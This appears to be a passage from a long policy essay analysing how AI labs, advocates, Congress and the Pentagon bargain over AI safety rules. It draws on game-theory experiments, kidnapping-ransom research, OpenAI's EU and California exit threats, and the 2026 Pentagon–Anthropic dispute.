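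OpenAI loosened its rules too. Since April 2025, its Preparedness Framework, the policy for handling dangerous capabilities, has allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Financial Times reported the same month that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days.

Dropping a pledge saves a lab money, so an insincere leader would nearly always do it once the pledge began to bind. A sincere leader might also do it if he thought that stopping alone would only hand the lead to someone more careless. Dropping a pledge therefore counts against a leader's sincerity but doesn't disprove it. It also lowers the value of the labs' other voluntary promises, since a commitment that a company can rewrite when it becomes expensive is little better than cheap talk.

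### Howard's test

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested a far more demanding test in June 2026, in a thread that Willison reproduces. The lab with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. Howard argued that the frontier would then stop advancing and that no lab could build up a dangerous amount of power. He doesn't want to slow AI down himself, but he thinks a leader who calls for a slowdown and has the best model should start with his own company.

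The proposal would not stop the frontier from advancing. Rivals could use the leading lab's model to build a better one, and the restriction would then apply to them instead. A lab that agreed to the proposal would give up its lead, and many sincere leaders would refuse because they believe the world is safer with their own company in front.

That makes Howard's idea a lopsided test. If 5% of sincere leaders and almost no insincere ones would accept, accepting would be close to proof of sincerity, but refusing would lower an observer's belief in a leader's sincerity only from 50% to about 49%. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a much milder version of the same restriction, keeping the company's best model out of its own research for two weeks. More leaders could accept that, so refusing it, or quietly abandoning it, would be stronger evidence of insincerity than refusing Howard's terms.

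### Sincere people and bad rules

Congress could be certain of a leader's motives and still not know whether to pass the law he wants. Amodei believes that the right choices can make AI's risks "very small". Lifland thinks this would take many years of slowdown, and probably an agreement with China. Both men seem sincere, yet they disagree about how much a law like Amodei's would achieve.

Self-interest doesn't make a rule bad, either. In the town with the Sunday ban, the effect on drinking depends on how many of the 100 customers switch to moonshine. If 90 switch, the ban does little good, however honest the Baptists are. If only five switch, it works even though the bootleggers support it out of greed.

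## Laboratory experiments on threats and shared catastrophe

Game theory works out how people would respond to threats and warnings if they calculated perfectly. How real people respond has to be observed, just as nobody could know how many of the town's 100 customers would switch to moonshine until the ban took effect. Experimenters have therefore had people play small versions of these games and recorded what they did.

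The players were mostly students or office workers, playing for a few dollars or for imaginary money. Their choices affected only each other, and the experiments included no investors, competing companies or anyone speaking for the public. The Max Planck Society's *A winning formula for climate change conferences?* acknowledges that a real climate conference is much more complicated than a laboratory game, but Manfred Milinski, who designed one of the games, is convinced that the game represents the basic interaction correctly. If he is right, the games can show which conditions make cooperation harder, though they would still be a much poorer guide to how often a trillion-dollar company would give way.

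### A road with gates

In 1960 the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Robert Krauss tested whether bargainers gain from being able to make threats. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong's *Resource Dilemma Games* (2016) describes how pairs of women played as two trucking companies, Acme and Bolt. Each player started with $4 and earned 60 cents per delivery, minus a cent for every second the trip took. The short route had a single lane, which the trucks entered from opposite ends, so when they met, one had to back up. The other route was so long that a player who took it lost 10 cents.

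According to PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology*, the players worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, and each pair made 20 trips. A pair that always took the long route would therefore have lost $4 of imaginary money between them.

Some pairs had no gates on the short road. In others, only Acme had a gate that could block it, and in the rest both players had one. Pairs without gates soon learned to share the road, and on average each player made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, both players earned less than players in pairs without gates, although Acme did better than Bolt. Pairs with two gates lost the most, because they got into standoffs that stopped both trucks while the costs mounted.

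Acme earned less with its gate than it would have if neither player had had one. This counts against the idea that a lab would profit by using the danger of its models to win immunity from lawsuits. Bolt also did better when only Acme had a gate than when both did, so advocates should hesitate before urging Congress to answer one threat with another.

The experiment does not show that Congress should lack the power to block dangerous models. Acme and Bolt had equal claims to the road, and closing a gate protected nobody, whereas a regulator that blocks a dangerous model protects people outside the negotiation, whose losses would not be included in either player's payoffs.

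Threats may work poorly partly because people resent them. PsyBlog gives the example of a neighbour who asks you to water the plants during a holiday. Most people would agree, but they would feel differently if the neighbour threatened to leave the television on at full volume if they refused.

In a second experiment, the players could speak to each other over headsets, but this made no significant difference to their earnings. In a third, the experimenters required them to speak on every trip. Pairs with one gate then did almost as well as pairs with none, but pairs with two gates improved very little. A requirement to meet, like the one in the White House Accord, may therefore be more useful than an invitation, but it is unlikely to be enough once both sides are making threats.

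*The Face of Bargaining* reports the same ranking for difficulty in reaching agreement, which was greatest when both players could threaten and somewhat less when only one could. Later studies found that many players learned to cope with the gates and earned more as the game went on. An AI catastrophe, however, could end the bargaining before anyone had learned much.

Threats can also raise joint earnings. In another bargaining experiment, based on a game similar to the prisoner's dilemma, pairs who could send only threats earned the most, followed by pairs who could send both threats and promises, pairs who could send only promises, and pairs who could send no messages. This result may differ from that of the gate experiment because a message can tell the other player what to expect before anyone loses money, whereas a closed gate costs money at once. Congress might therefore do better to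 announce early that it will refuse immunity than to surprise a lab with a penalty.

*The Bamberg Trucking Game* (Nalis, Schütz and Pastukhov, 2018) changed the game so that each driver could also deliver the other's load on the way back. Helping carried no risk, and by helping each other the players could deliver about twice as much as by sharing the road. Yet just under a third of the participants or pairs discovered this, in one version with 154 people and another with 112. General mental ability made no difference.

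Nalis and colleagues connect such failures to the "fixed-pie bias", the belief that one side can gain only what the other loses. Advocates who treat every request from a lab as a ransom demand could make this mistake about a law requiring audits, which might benefit both sides.

### Chicken with a neutral adviser

In *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad*, Duffy and Feltovich (2010) studied something closer to the standoff between a lab and Congress. They had 192 people, mainly University of Pittsburgh undergraduates, play 40 rounds of Chicken against changing opponents. Each player got 7 points if both yielded and nothing if neither did. If only one yielded, that player got 3 and the other got 9. The experimenters paid $1 a point for two randomly chosen rounds, and players earned about $15 on average, including a $5 show-up fee.

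In the equilibrium where both players choose at random, each yields 60% of the time and they crash in 16% of rounds. Without advice, the students yielded 59% of the time and crashed in 15.9% of rounds. But play settled near the prediction in only seven of the 16 sessions. In the others, one side tended to yield more than the other, even though both had the same payoffs. Something similar could happen in politics if Congress got into the habit of giving way.

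In half of the rounds, a computer privately recommended a choice to each player. The players knew how often it would recommend each combination, and they were free to ignore it. Each group received one of four kinds of advice:

| Advice | Followed | Neither yields | One yields | Both yield | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.9% | 49.7% | 34.3% | 5.39 |
| One player yields, chosen by a coin toss | 67% | 11.3% | 56.5% | 32.3% | 5.65 |
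| One yields two-thirds of the time; otherwise both yield | 73% | 14.0% | 57.9% | 28.1% | 5.44 |
| One yields 80% of the time; otherwise neither does | 54% | 19.2% | 48.1% | 32.7% | 5.18 |
| Both yield 80% of the time; otherwise one does | 60% | 16.9% | 46.9% | 36.3% | 5.35 |

The coin toss cut crashes by more than a quarter, but the gain in average points was too small to be statistically significant. A neutral coordinator helped a little, and only when it gave a certain kind of advice.

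If everyone had followed the advice in the last row, each player would have earned 6.8 points, more than under any of the other advice. But over the last five rounds, players followed it only about half the time, because ignoring it was too tempting. A player advised to yield knew there was an eight-in-nine chance that the opponent had also been advised to yield. If the opponent followed the advice, yielding would earn 6.56 points on average and standing firm would earn 8.

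If the labs were playing Chicken, a standards body that advised them all to pause would face the same problem, since each lab would gain by carrying on while the others paused. In the experiment, a 1.5-point penalty for ignoring the advice would have made following it worthwhile for anyone who expected the opponent to follow it too. This supports the labs' request for a law that binds all of them. If they were playing a stag hunt instead, trusting each other to pause could be enough without a penalty.

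That trust is hard to establish. In *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, Cason and Sharma (2007) used another version of Chicken and recommended choices that would have raised both players' earnings. Duffy and Feltovich report that players followed the advice about 80% of the time. When Cason and Sharma replaced one player with a robot that always obeyed, the remaining humans followed the advice as the theory predicted, even when another person received the robot's earnings. The earlier refusals therefore came from doubt about what the other player would do, not from ill will or envy.

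Embedded evaluators could reduce that doubt among AI labs. Advocates could not easily do this job because they lack access to the labs and are not neutral.

Later experiments have usually found that people follow advice when they would benefit from following it if others did too, and ignore it otherwise. But even good advice is less effective when the players' payoffs are unequal. That is a reason for caution here, since a leading lab, a struggling rival and Congress would gain or lose different amounts from a slowdown.

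### Paying to prevent a shared loss

Milinski and colleagues designed a game in 2008 in which no player can escape the loss alone, whereas a player in Chicken can escape the crash by yielding. As Milinski (2026) describes it in *Economic Games*, groups of students had ten rounds to collect a target sum from money the experimenters had given them. If a group missed the target, each member had a 90% chance of losing everything they had left. Only half of the groups reached the target.

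Suppose six players have $10 each and must raise $30 between them. If each gives $5, everyone keeps $5 for certain. If they miss the target, a player who gave nothing has a 10% chance of keeping $10, worth $1 on average. Everyone is much better off if the group succeeds, but each player would like the others to pay.

Suppose one player gives only $2. The other five can still save the group by giving $5.60 each, which leaves them with $4.40. If they refuse to give more than their fair share of $5, the group raises $27 and misses the target, and each of them would keep only 50 cents on average. They have good reason to pay extra, and if they do, the player who gave $2 keeps $8.

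Milinski calls such players extortioners because, in the successful groups, they made fair players cover the shortfall and gained a lot themselves. They could do this by holding back contributions and relying on the others' fear of losing everything, without saying anything threatening.

A frontier lab could do the same by spending less on safety and expecting governments or more careful labs to make up the difference. If it then asked for public money for its own safety tests, advocates would have reason to treat the request as a demand for a privilege, even if the tests were useful. Unlike the fair players, Congress could require the lab to pay for the tests.

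Milinski also describes an extortion strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The extortioner cooperates in slightly more than half of the rounds, defects in the rest, and answers defection with defection. In an example game, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If the extortioner cooperates 55% of the time, a partner who always cooperates averages 1.65 points per round, more than the 1 from mutual defection, and the extortioner averages 3.9.

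Two extortioners who meet end up defecting against each other, much as two players with gates blocked each other's trucks. This limits how common extortion can become. In experiments with competitive settings, about 40% of players were potential extortioners.

Groups can also choose extortioners to represent them. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (2015), Milinski divided groups of 18 players into six "countries" of three, which played three ten-round games. Milinski and colleagues concluded in 2016 that people choose representatives who use extortion to enforce cooperation. Investors might likewise prefer a chief executive who lets rivals slow down first, so replacing an executive with a more cautious one may change less than advocates hope.

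### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Unlike the students in Milinski's game, who knew exactly how much money they needed, climate negotiators face an uncertain target. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg note that the UN climate convention implies a critical concentration of greenhouse gases, beyond which climate change becomes dangerous. In experiments published in 2012, they tested what happens when people are unsure where such a threshold is.

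When players knew where the threshold for catastrophe was, fear of crossing it made them almost certain to cooperate, even if they did not know how much damage crossing it would do. When they did not know where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

An invented example shows why. Ten players have $20 each, and everyone loses $15 unless they raise $100 together. If nine of them give $10 each, the tenth is better off giving the last $10 than losing $15. The same is true if the loss could be anything from $10 to $20, because the average loss is still $15. But as in a stag hunt, nobody has a reason to give if nobody else does.

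Suppose instead that the sum needed could be anything between $50 and $150, with every value equally likely. Within that range, an extra dollar lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which saves each of the ten players 15 cents on average, or $1.50 in total. The players are now in a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better to keep the dollar even though the group would be better off if everybody gave.

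Real labs can only guess where the danger starts, unlike the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so pacing may be harder to sustain than the model suggests.

Barrett and Dannenberg thought their result explained why countries agree on a goal of avoiding catastrophe and then act as if they were unaware of the risk. The same explanation could apply to lab leaders who endorse pacing AI development but continue to race. Sincere people might behave in this seemingly insincere way if they were unsure where the danger began.

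Warnings about how bad a disaster would be may not increase giving much. In the example, raising the loss from $15 to $60 makes an extra dollar worth only 60 cents to the giver, and the loss would have to exceed $100 before giving paid for itself. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone may well put the loss far above $100, but no laboratory game can test how people behave when the stakes are that high.

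Better measurement could encourage contributions even when the stakes are much lower. If research narrowed the range to between $95 and $105, each extra dollar within it would lower the chance of disaster by ten percentage points and save the giver $1.50 on average. Players who trusted one another to contribute would then benefit from contributing themselves, even though the disaster was no smaller. Giving outside evaluators access could therefore make labs more willing to slow down, if the evaluators identified dangerous capabilities and shared the results with every lab.

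A law can also set a clear threshold before scientists find the real one. In the example, a $15 fine for anyone who gave less than $15 would make it worthwhile for everyone to give that amount, and the group would raise the $150 needed in the worst case. Amodei's proposed waiting period would give labs a similarly clear rule, because a company can count days without knowing exactly when its models become dangerous. Legislators could still choose too short a wait, so the agency's power to lengthen it matters as much as the number of days the law first sets.

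## What happened when threats were refused or paid

The players in those experiments risked a few dollars at most. Kidnappings and political disputes show what people do when they have far more to lose. But governments are not randomly assigned to refuse or pay, so it is much harder to tell whether their choice caused what happened next.

### Ransoms and later kidnappings

The American rule against paying ransom grew out of President Nixon's response to a single crisis in 1973, when terrorists in Sudan were holding two Americans. According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), Nixon told reporters that his government would not give in to blackmail: "we cannot do so and we will not do so". The terrorists heard the news and murdered both Americans and a Belgian official hours later.

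Ransom money pays for further attacks, and freeing prisoners undermines the courts that convicted them. Both are reasons to refuse concessions even if refusing doesn't discourage kidnapping, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, compared three groups of countries that differed in how often they made concessions. They used a Poisson changepoint model, which treats kidnappings as random events with an average rate and estimates when that rate changed. Between 2001 and 2013, terrorists' negotiating successes encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group of countries. Over the longer period from 1978 to 2013, the increase was 26% to 57%.

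*To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), from the think tank New America, covers at least 1,185 Westerners from 32 countries taken hostage by terrorists, militants and pirates since 2001. It finds no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. New America's *American Hostages More Likely to Remain in Captivity or Die* (2017) reports that American hostages were more than twice as likely as the average Western hostage to remain captive, die in captivity or be murdered. Most of the murdered hostages were American or British, and both governments refuse to pay ransoms.

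As early as the 1970s, RAND researchers had found little correlation between negotiating policy and political kidnappings. Kidnappers gained publicity and threw governments into crisis even when they got none of what they demanded. They also made most of their demands on foreign governments, so the captors of an American often had no reason to care if Washington would pay. Brian Jenkins, who worked on hostage policy at RAND in those years, reviewed the question in 2018 and still doubted that the no-concessions policy deterred kidnappers.

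### Why the studies disagree

Both sides could be right, because they are partly measuring different things. Brandt and colleagues estimated how many further kidnappings follow a success, while New America's starkest finding concerns what happens to people already taken. For example, a government that refuses to pay might see ten kidnappings, in which five hostages die or never come home. If paying halved that risk but led to 64% to 87% more kidnappings, the number of hostages lost would fall slightly, to between 4.1 and 4.7. But six to nine more people would be kidnapped, and the captors would have more money for attacks.

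Selection bias could explain the disagreement about numbers. Countries that refuse to pay ransoms differ from paying countries in other ways too, including how many of their citizens work in dangerous places and how much attention a captor gets for taking one. Missing cases make the comparison even less reliable, because families and employers who pay often keep quiet, and researchers may never learn of a kidnapping that ends quickly. The invented figures below show how these two problems could hide a real deterrent effect.

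| | Country that refuses | Country that pays |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens in dangerous places | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| True chance that each is taken | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Kidnappings | 20 | 6 |
| Kidnappings settled in secret | 0 | 3 |
| Kidnappings on record | 20 | 3 |
| Apparent chance that each is taken | 0.2% | 0.15% |

In this example, refusal lowers each citizen's risk by a third, yet the country that refuses has more recorded kidnappings, both in total and per citizen. New America drew its data from public sources and from Hostage US, a charity that supports hostages' families, so it could well have missed quiet settlements in Europe. But the missing cases would include successful releases, so the true difference in survival between Americans and Europeans might be even larger than it appears.

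Brandt and colleagues partly avoid the first problem by following groups of countries over time, but their method has a different weakness. When a state collapses into civil war, kidnappers may become both more numerous and better at getting what they want. Concessions and kidnappings would then rise together even if neither caused the other. Sandler accepts that Americans would be the leading target whatever their government did, but argues that paying would have made matters worse. That seems plausible, but the size of the effect is uncertain and was considerably smaller over the longer period.

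### OpenAI and the European Union

AI companies have so far threatened to withdraw their products, a much milder threat than a kidnapper's. In May 2023, while the European Union was still drafting its AI Act, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply but would "cease operating" in the EU if it could not. He worried that the law might classify OpenAI's general-purpose models as high-risk. Thierry Breton, the EU commissioner for the internal market, accused the company of "attempting blackmail" and said the rules were not negotiable. Within two days of his London remark, Altman wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave.

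Read literally, his remark was hardly a threat, because a company that cannot comply with a law has to stop doing what the law forbids. It was a threat in Schelling's sense only if OpenAI could have complied and meant to leave anyway.

By leaving, OpenAI would have lost a market of about 450 million people, and its rivals would have taken the customers. The company had also just shown how much it wanted to stay. When Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT at the end of March, OpenAI took the service offline there, added privacy notices and age checks, and restored it about four weeks later.

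The EU passed the Act in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. OpenAI stayed in the EU and also agreed to sign its voluntary code of practice for such models, which Meta refused to sign.

The final Act gave OpenAI some of what it wanted by setting separate, lighter duties for general-purpose models instead of treating them all as high-risk. But OpenAI had lobbied privately for this in 2022, and France, Germany and Italy pushed for lighter rules in late 2023 with their own AI companies in mind. Altman's threat to leave probably contributed little, since he had withdrawn it months before the final negotiations.

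### Warnings of departure from California

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo outside audits and be able to shut their models down. That month OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had paused talks about expanding its San Francisco offices. Eight California Democrats in Congress warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or decline to release models in the state.

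The bill's sponsor, Scott Wiener, answered that it covered any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. This made moving nearly pointless. If complying cost a lab 10 and moving cost it 50, a lab that moved but kept its Californian customers would pay 60. To avoid the law, it would also have to give up its customers in one of the largest economies in the world. Pausing an office expansion is much cheaper, so that threat was more believable, but carrying it out would have done the state less harm.

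Some owners do move their companies. Musk announced in July 2024 that SpaceX and the social network X would leave for Texas, citing a California law about schools and gender identity. A month later he supported SB 1047. The move had little to do with compliance costs, so a calculation like the one above would not have predicted it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost and ignored how people used them, but he also pointed out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Wanting to keep them may have influenced him. Because of the veto, nobody found out whether any company would have left. Threats are generally hard to judge for this reason, since a government that gives in never learns whether the threat was a bluff.

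Newsom signed a successor, SB 53, a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all kept their headquarters in California. This is good evidence against the claim that any state safety law would drive the industry away. But SB 53 lacks the earlier bill's audits and shutdown requirement, so the companies' staying doesn't show how they would respond to stricter requirements.

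By October 2025 OpenAI had shifted from using its presence in California as what Voss calls negative leverage, the ability to hurt the other side, to using it as positive leverage, the ability to give the other side something it wants. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was deciding whether to challenge the company's new corporate structure, and Altman said he had assured Bonta that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if the state sued. Bonta then announced that he would not oppose the restructuring and that OpenAI had committed to remain in the state.

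### The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic

In February 2026 an AI company, Anthropic, was itself threatened. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024 under a contract that prohibited its use for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes these limits as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or shut down a model already in the department's systems. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two.

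On February 24 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other federal agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production, to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

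Anthropic refused a day before the deadline. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that the company "cannot in good conscience accede to their request". He pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security. He said that if the department preferred another supplier, Anthropic would help it switch without disrupting military operations.

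The penalties began more than an hour before the deadline expired, when President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, and wrote that American troops would "never be held hostage by the ideological whims of Big Tech". In March he designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws.

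Hegseth's ultimatum fits the four conditions of hostage-style bargaining better than Anthropic's conduct does. He controlled the penalty, made it depend on a refusal and wanted a concession at Anthropic's expense. The courts later disputed the fourth condition, whether he would have imposed the penalty without the bargaining. The hostage comparison does not suit Anthropic's conduct because the limits had been in the contract from the start, and the company could not disable models in use and had offered an orderly handover.

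Carrying out the threat hurt both sides. Anthropic stood to lose an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, and it told the court that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. The department had to replace a tool it valued. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked migration to other companies' models. Citing a BBC story, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) reported that the change still ran about two months late because so many systems depended on Claude. One of them was Maven, which the military uses to sort and analyse intelligence.

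Officials also acted as though they still wanted a deal. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, one of his under secretaries emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close". In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its Mythos model.

Two courts reached opposite conclusions. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She found that officials had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising them in public, and wrote that the department was free to choose its suppliers but not to impose such broad penalties. The appeals court in Washington had declined in April to suspend the second designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026), and on September 25 it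 upheld that designation by two votes to one. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

The judges were in effect arguing about Schelling's distinction between a warning and a threat. Hegseth's ultimatum was largely a warning if the department would have excluded any supplier with such restrictions for operational reasons, and a threat if the department imposed the penalty to make Anthropic suffer for refusing. The ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic is the strongest evidence that it was a threat, because the ban did nothing to make military software more reliable.

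The department had stopped using Claude by early October. That month, Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted from three earlier cases, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, that the court would probably agree to rehear it. So far, Anthropic has kept its two restrictions but lost the department as a customer, and one of the two designations still stands.

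### What made the refusal credible

Anthropic could refuse by withholding its signature. It also had a good outside option, because it could survive without military work. The contract would have supplied at most about 0.15% of the annual revenue that Anthropic was on course for by August, though its revenue was smaller in February. The designation put far more than the contract at risk, but Anthropic could ask a court to limit the damage, and within a month it won a temporary order against most of the penalties.

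Amodei had also made it hard for himself to back down. In January he had published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic said that giving up its restrictions would betray its founding purpose. Anthropic presents itself to customers and recruits as the careful AI company, so a retreat would have hurt its reputation with both groups. His public refusal a day before the deadline would have made that damage worse.

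Yielding might not have protected Anthropic much either. In Schelling's account, victims give in only if they believe the threatener will then hold back. The government later argued in court that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. Lin read this as conceding that accepting the terms would not have saved the company. Amodei could not have known of that argument in February, but he did know that the same officials were calling Anthropic both dangerous and indispensable.

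The threat didn't move Anthropic, but other suppliers also saw it. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break, and Google and xAI also expanded their work with the military. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. An extorter with twenty targets may gain from punishing one of them, and the Pentagon could have gained in the same way. But Hegseth had told Amodei that other suppliers never raised such concerns, so the Pentagon may not have needed to frighten them.

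### How far the kidnapping figures carry over

The finding that concessions bring more kidnappings is most relevant to demands for privileges. A company that wins relief from a state law by threatening to leave can threaten the next state too, and other companies will notice. If a legislature received five such threats in a year, and conceding had the effect that Brandt and colleagues estimated for 2001–2013, it could expect eight or nine instead. That figure is only an illustration. Threats to leave could multiply faster than kidnappings, because kidnappers have to find and guard a new victim each time, while a company only has to write another letter.

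Refusing an exit threat is also much safer than refusing a kidnapper, who may kill the hostage. If OpenAI had left the EU, the EU could have amended the law and OpenAI could have returned, as ChatGPT returned to Italy. A legislature can therefore risk finding out whether a company is bluffing, provided that temporarily losing the product would not endanger people.

A company's exit from Europe would do little to reduce the risk of a catastrophe there. The company could still build a model elsewhere that helped someone release a pathogen, and Europeans would have less say over how it operated. Regulators who fear a catastrophe therefore have some reason to want the company to stay where they can inspect it, and the company could exploit that.

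Legislators can learn almost nothing from these figures about a case in which the supposed hostage is all of humanity. Brandt and colleagues could estimate an effect because there were many kidnappings, and because kidnappers who killed a hostage usually lived to take another. Human extinction could happen only once, and it would kill the lab's own leaders and shareholders too. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reported that Anthropic's share prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" alongside its dispute with the Pentagon. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this is weak evidence of sincerity. Still, the warning would be odd behavior for a hostage-taker, because it could deter the investors whose money he wants.

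Missing cases are probably a bigger problem for AI than for kidnapping, because the threats that worked best may never have become public. A company that wants an exemption can tell a governor privately that it will build its next data centre in another state, and if the governor drops the proposal, neither has any reason to mention it. Altman's remark in London is on record because he made it to reporters, and the public learned of Hegseth's threats from Amodei's statement two days after the meeting.

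## What advocates can refuse, and what they can offer

Anthropic could turn the Pentagon down because the Pentagon needed its signature. Labs rarely need anything that specific from advocates, but they do want some things advocates have, such as endorsements, expert labour and influence with voters and legislators. Advocates can also sometimes use a lawsuit or a ballot measure against a lab. How much bargaining power each gives depends on whether withholding or using it would hurt the lab, whether the people who hold it would act together, and whether the lab believes they would.

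### Dividing 100

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a rule for how two bargainers would divide a gain. Each side has an outside option, which is what it gets if there is no deal. Nash's solution is the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their outside options.

Suppose a lab and the advocates' allies in Congress can agree on a law worth 100 units in total, and its terms decide who gets how much. If the no-deal result is *a* for the advocates and *b* for the lab, the advocates get

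50 + (*a* − *b*)/2

and the lab gets the rest.

| Situation | Advocates' no-deal result | Lab's no-deal result | Advocates get | Lab gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side has an alternative | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Advocates have a rival bill | 20 | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| The rival bill would also hurt the lab | 20 | −10 | 65 | 35 |
| The lab makes a threat | −40 | 0 | 30 | 70 |
| The threatened harm would hit the lab too | −40 | −40 | 50 | 50 |

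The outside option of 20 could be a rival bill worth 60 to advocates with a one-in-three chance of passing. If that bill would also leave the lab 30 worse off, the lab's no-deal result falls to −10 and the advocates' share rises to 65. Advocates who push such a bill aren't taking a hostage, because they would want it to pass even if the lab had nothing to give them.

In this model, a threat that hurts only the public is very effective, but a disaster that would hurt both sides equally gives the lab no advantage. Tough talk isn't in the formula, so it helps only if it changes one of the no-deal results, for instance by making the rival bill more likely to pass.

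Nash's solution assumes that both sides know these numbers, bargain equally well and would carry out their threats. Nobody can measure a law's value to a lab this exactly, so the model is better for identifying what strengthens a bargainer than for estimating by how much.

### People who can say no

A lab can't train models without its employees, but one resignation does it little harm. Axios reported that when Coxon left Anthropic, his colleague Hubinger wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. But Hubinger stayed, writing that he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". If two people who agree about the risk make opposite choices, a mass walkout will be hard to organise. In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio advised people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. A lab would have reason to worry if it expected hundreds to follow that advice, but the employees who signed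 the July statement on pacing did not commit to leaving.

Job candidates may have more influence than they realise. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz, Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few do, he writes, those companies become "much more interested" in the practice. Amodei has an obvious interest in telling this story, and Mowshowitz worries that some candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good cultural fit. Still, a candidate with two good offers gives up little by choosing the lab that lets its evaluators publish freely, so labs can easily believe that candidates will do so.

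Congress can refuse labs a privilege, such as relief from state law, by not passing it. But advocates who want restraints on labs, such as an audit requirement, need a majority that will act, and in mid-September they didn't have one. The Senate had proposals for an AI kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a safety law, but senators expected none of them to advance, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

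California's attorney general, Bonta, didn't need a majority to negotiate with OpenAI, because he could have challenged its restructuring in court. In his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), he said he had won concessions on safety and on the use of the company's charitable assets. One concession required the nonprofit that controls OpenAI to appoint another director who doesn't also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano took that seat in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. In *OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the deal, its critics count only two such directors out of 11 and argue that OpenAI met the minimum requirement without honouring its intent.

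Private plaintiffs can also act alone, but they usually have to show that someone has already suffered harm. Lawsuits are therefore more useful against a chatbot that hurts teenagers than against a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet.

### What outside groups can offer or withhold

Advocacy groups can offer or refuse endorsements, which politicians value. When the FRONTIER Act, a federal AI safety bill, came out, the Alliance for a Better Future was among the supporters who commented, calling it "a serious step forward" (Capitol Releases).

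Withholding an endorsement gives a group little leverage because a lab or a bill's sponsor can seek one elsewhere. Suppose any one of 20 groups could give a bill the safety credentials it needs, and each has a 90% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 refuse is about 12%. A group has more leverage if its reputation is hard to replace, or if it agrees on terms with other groups in advance.

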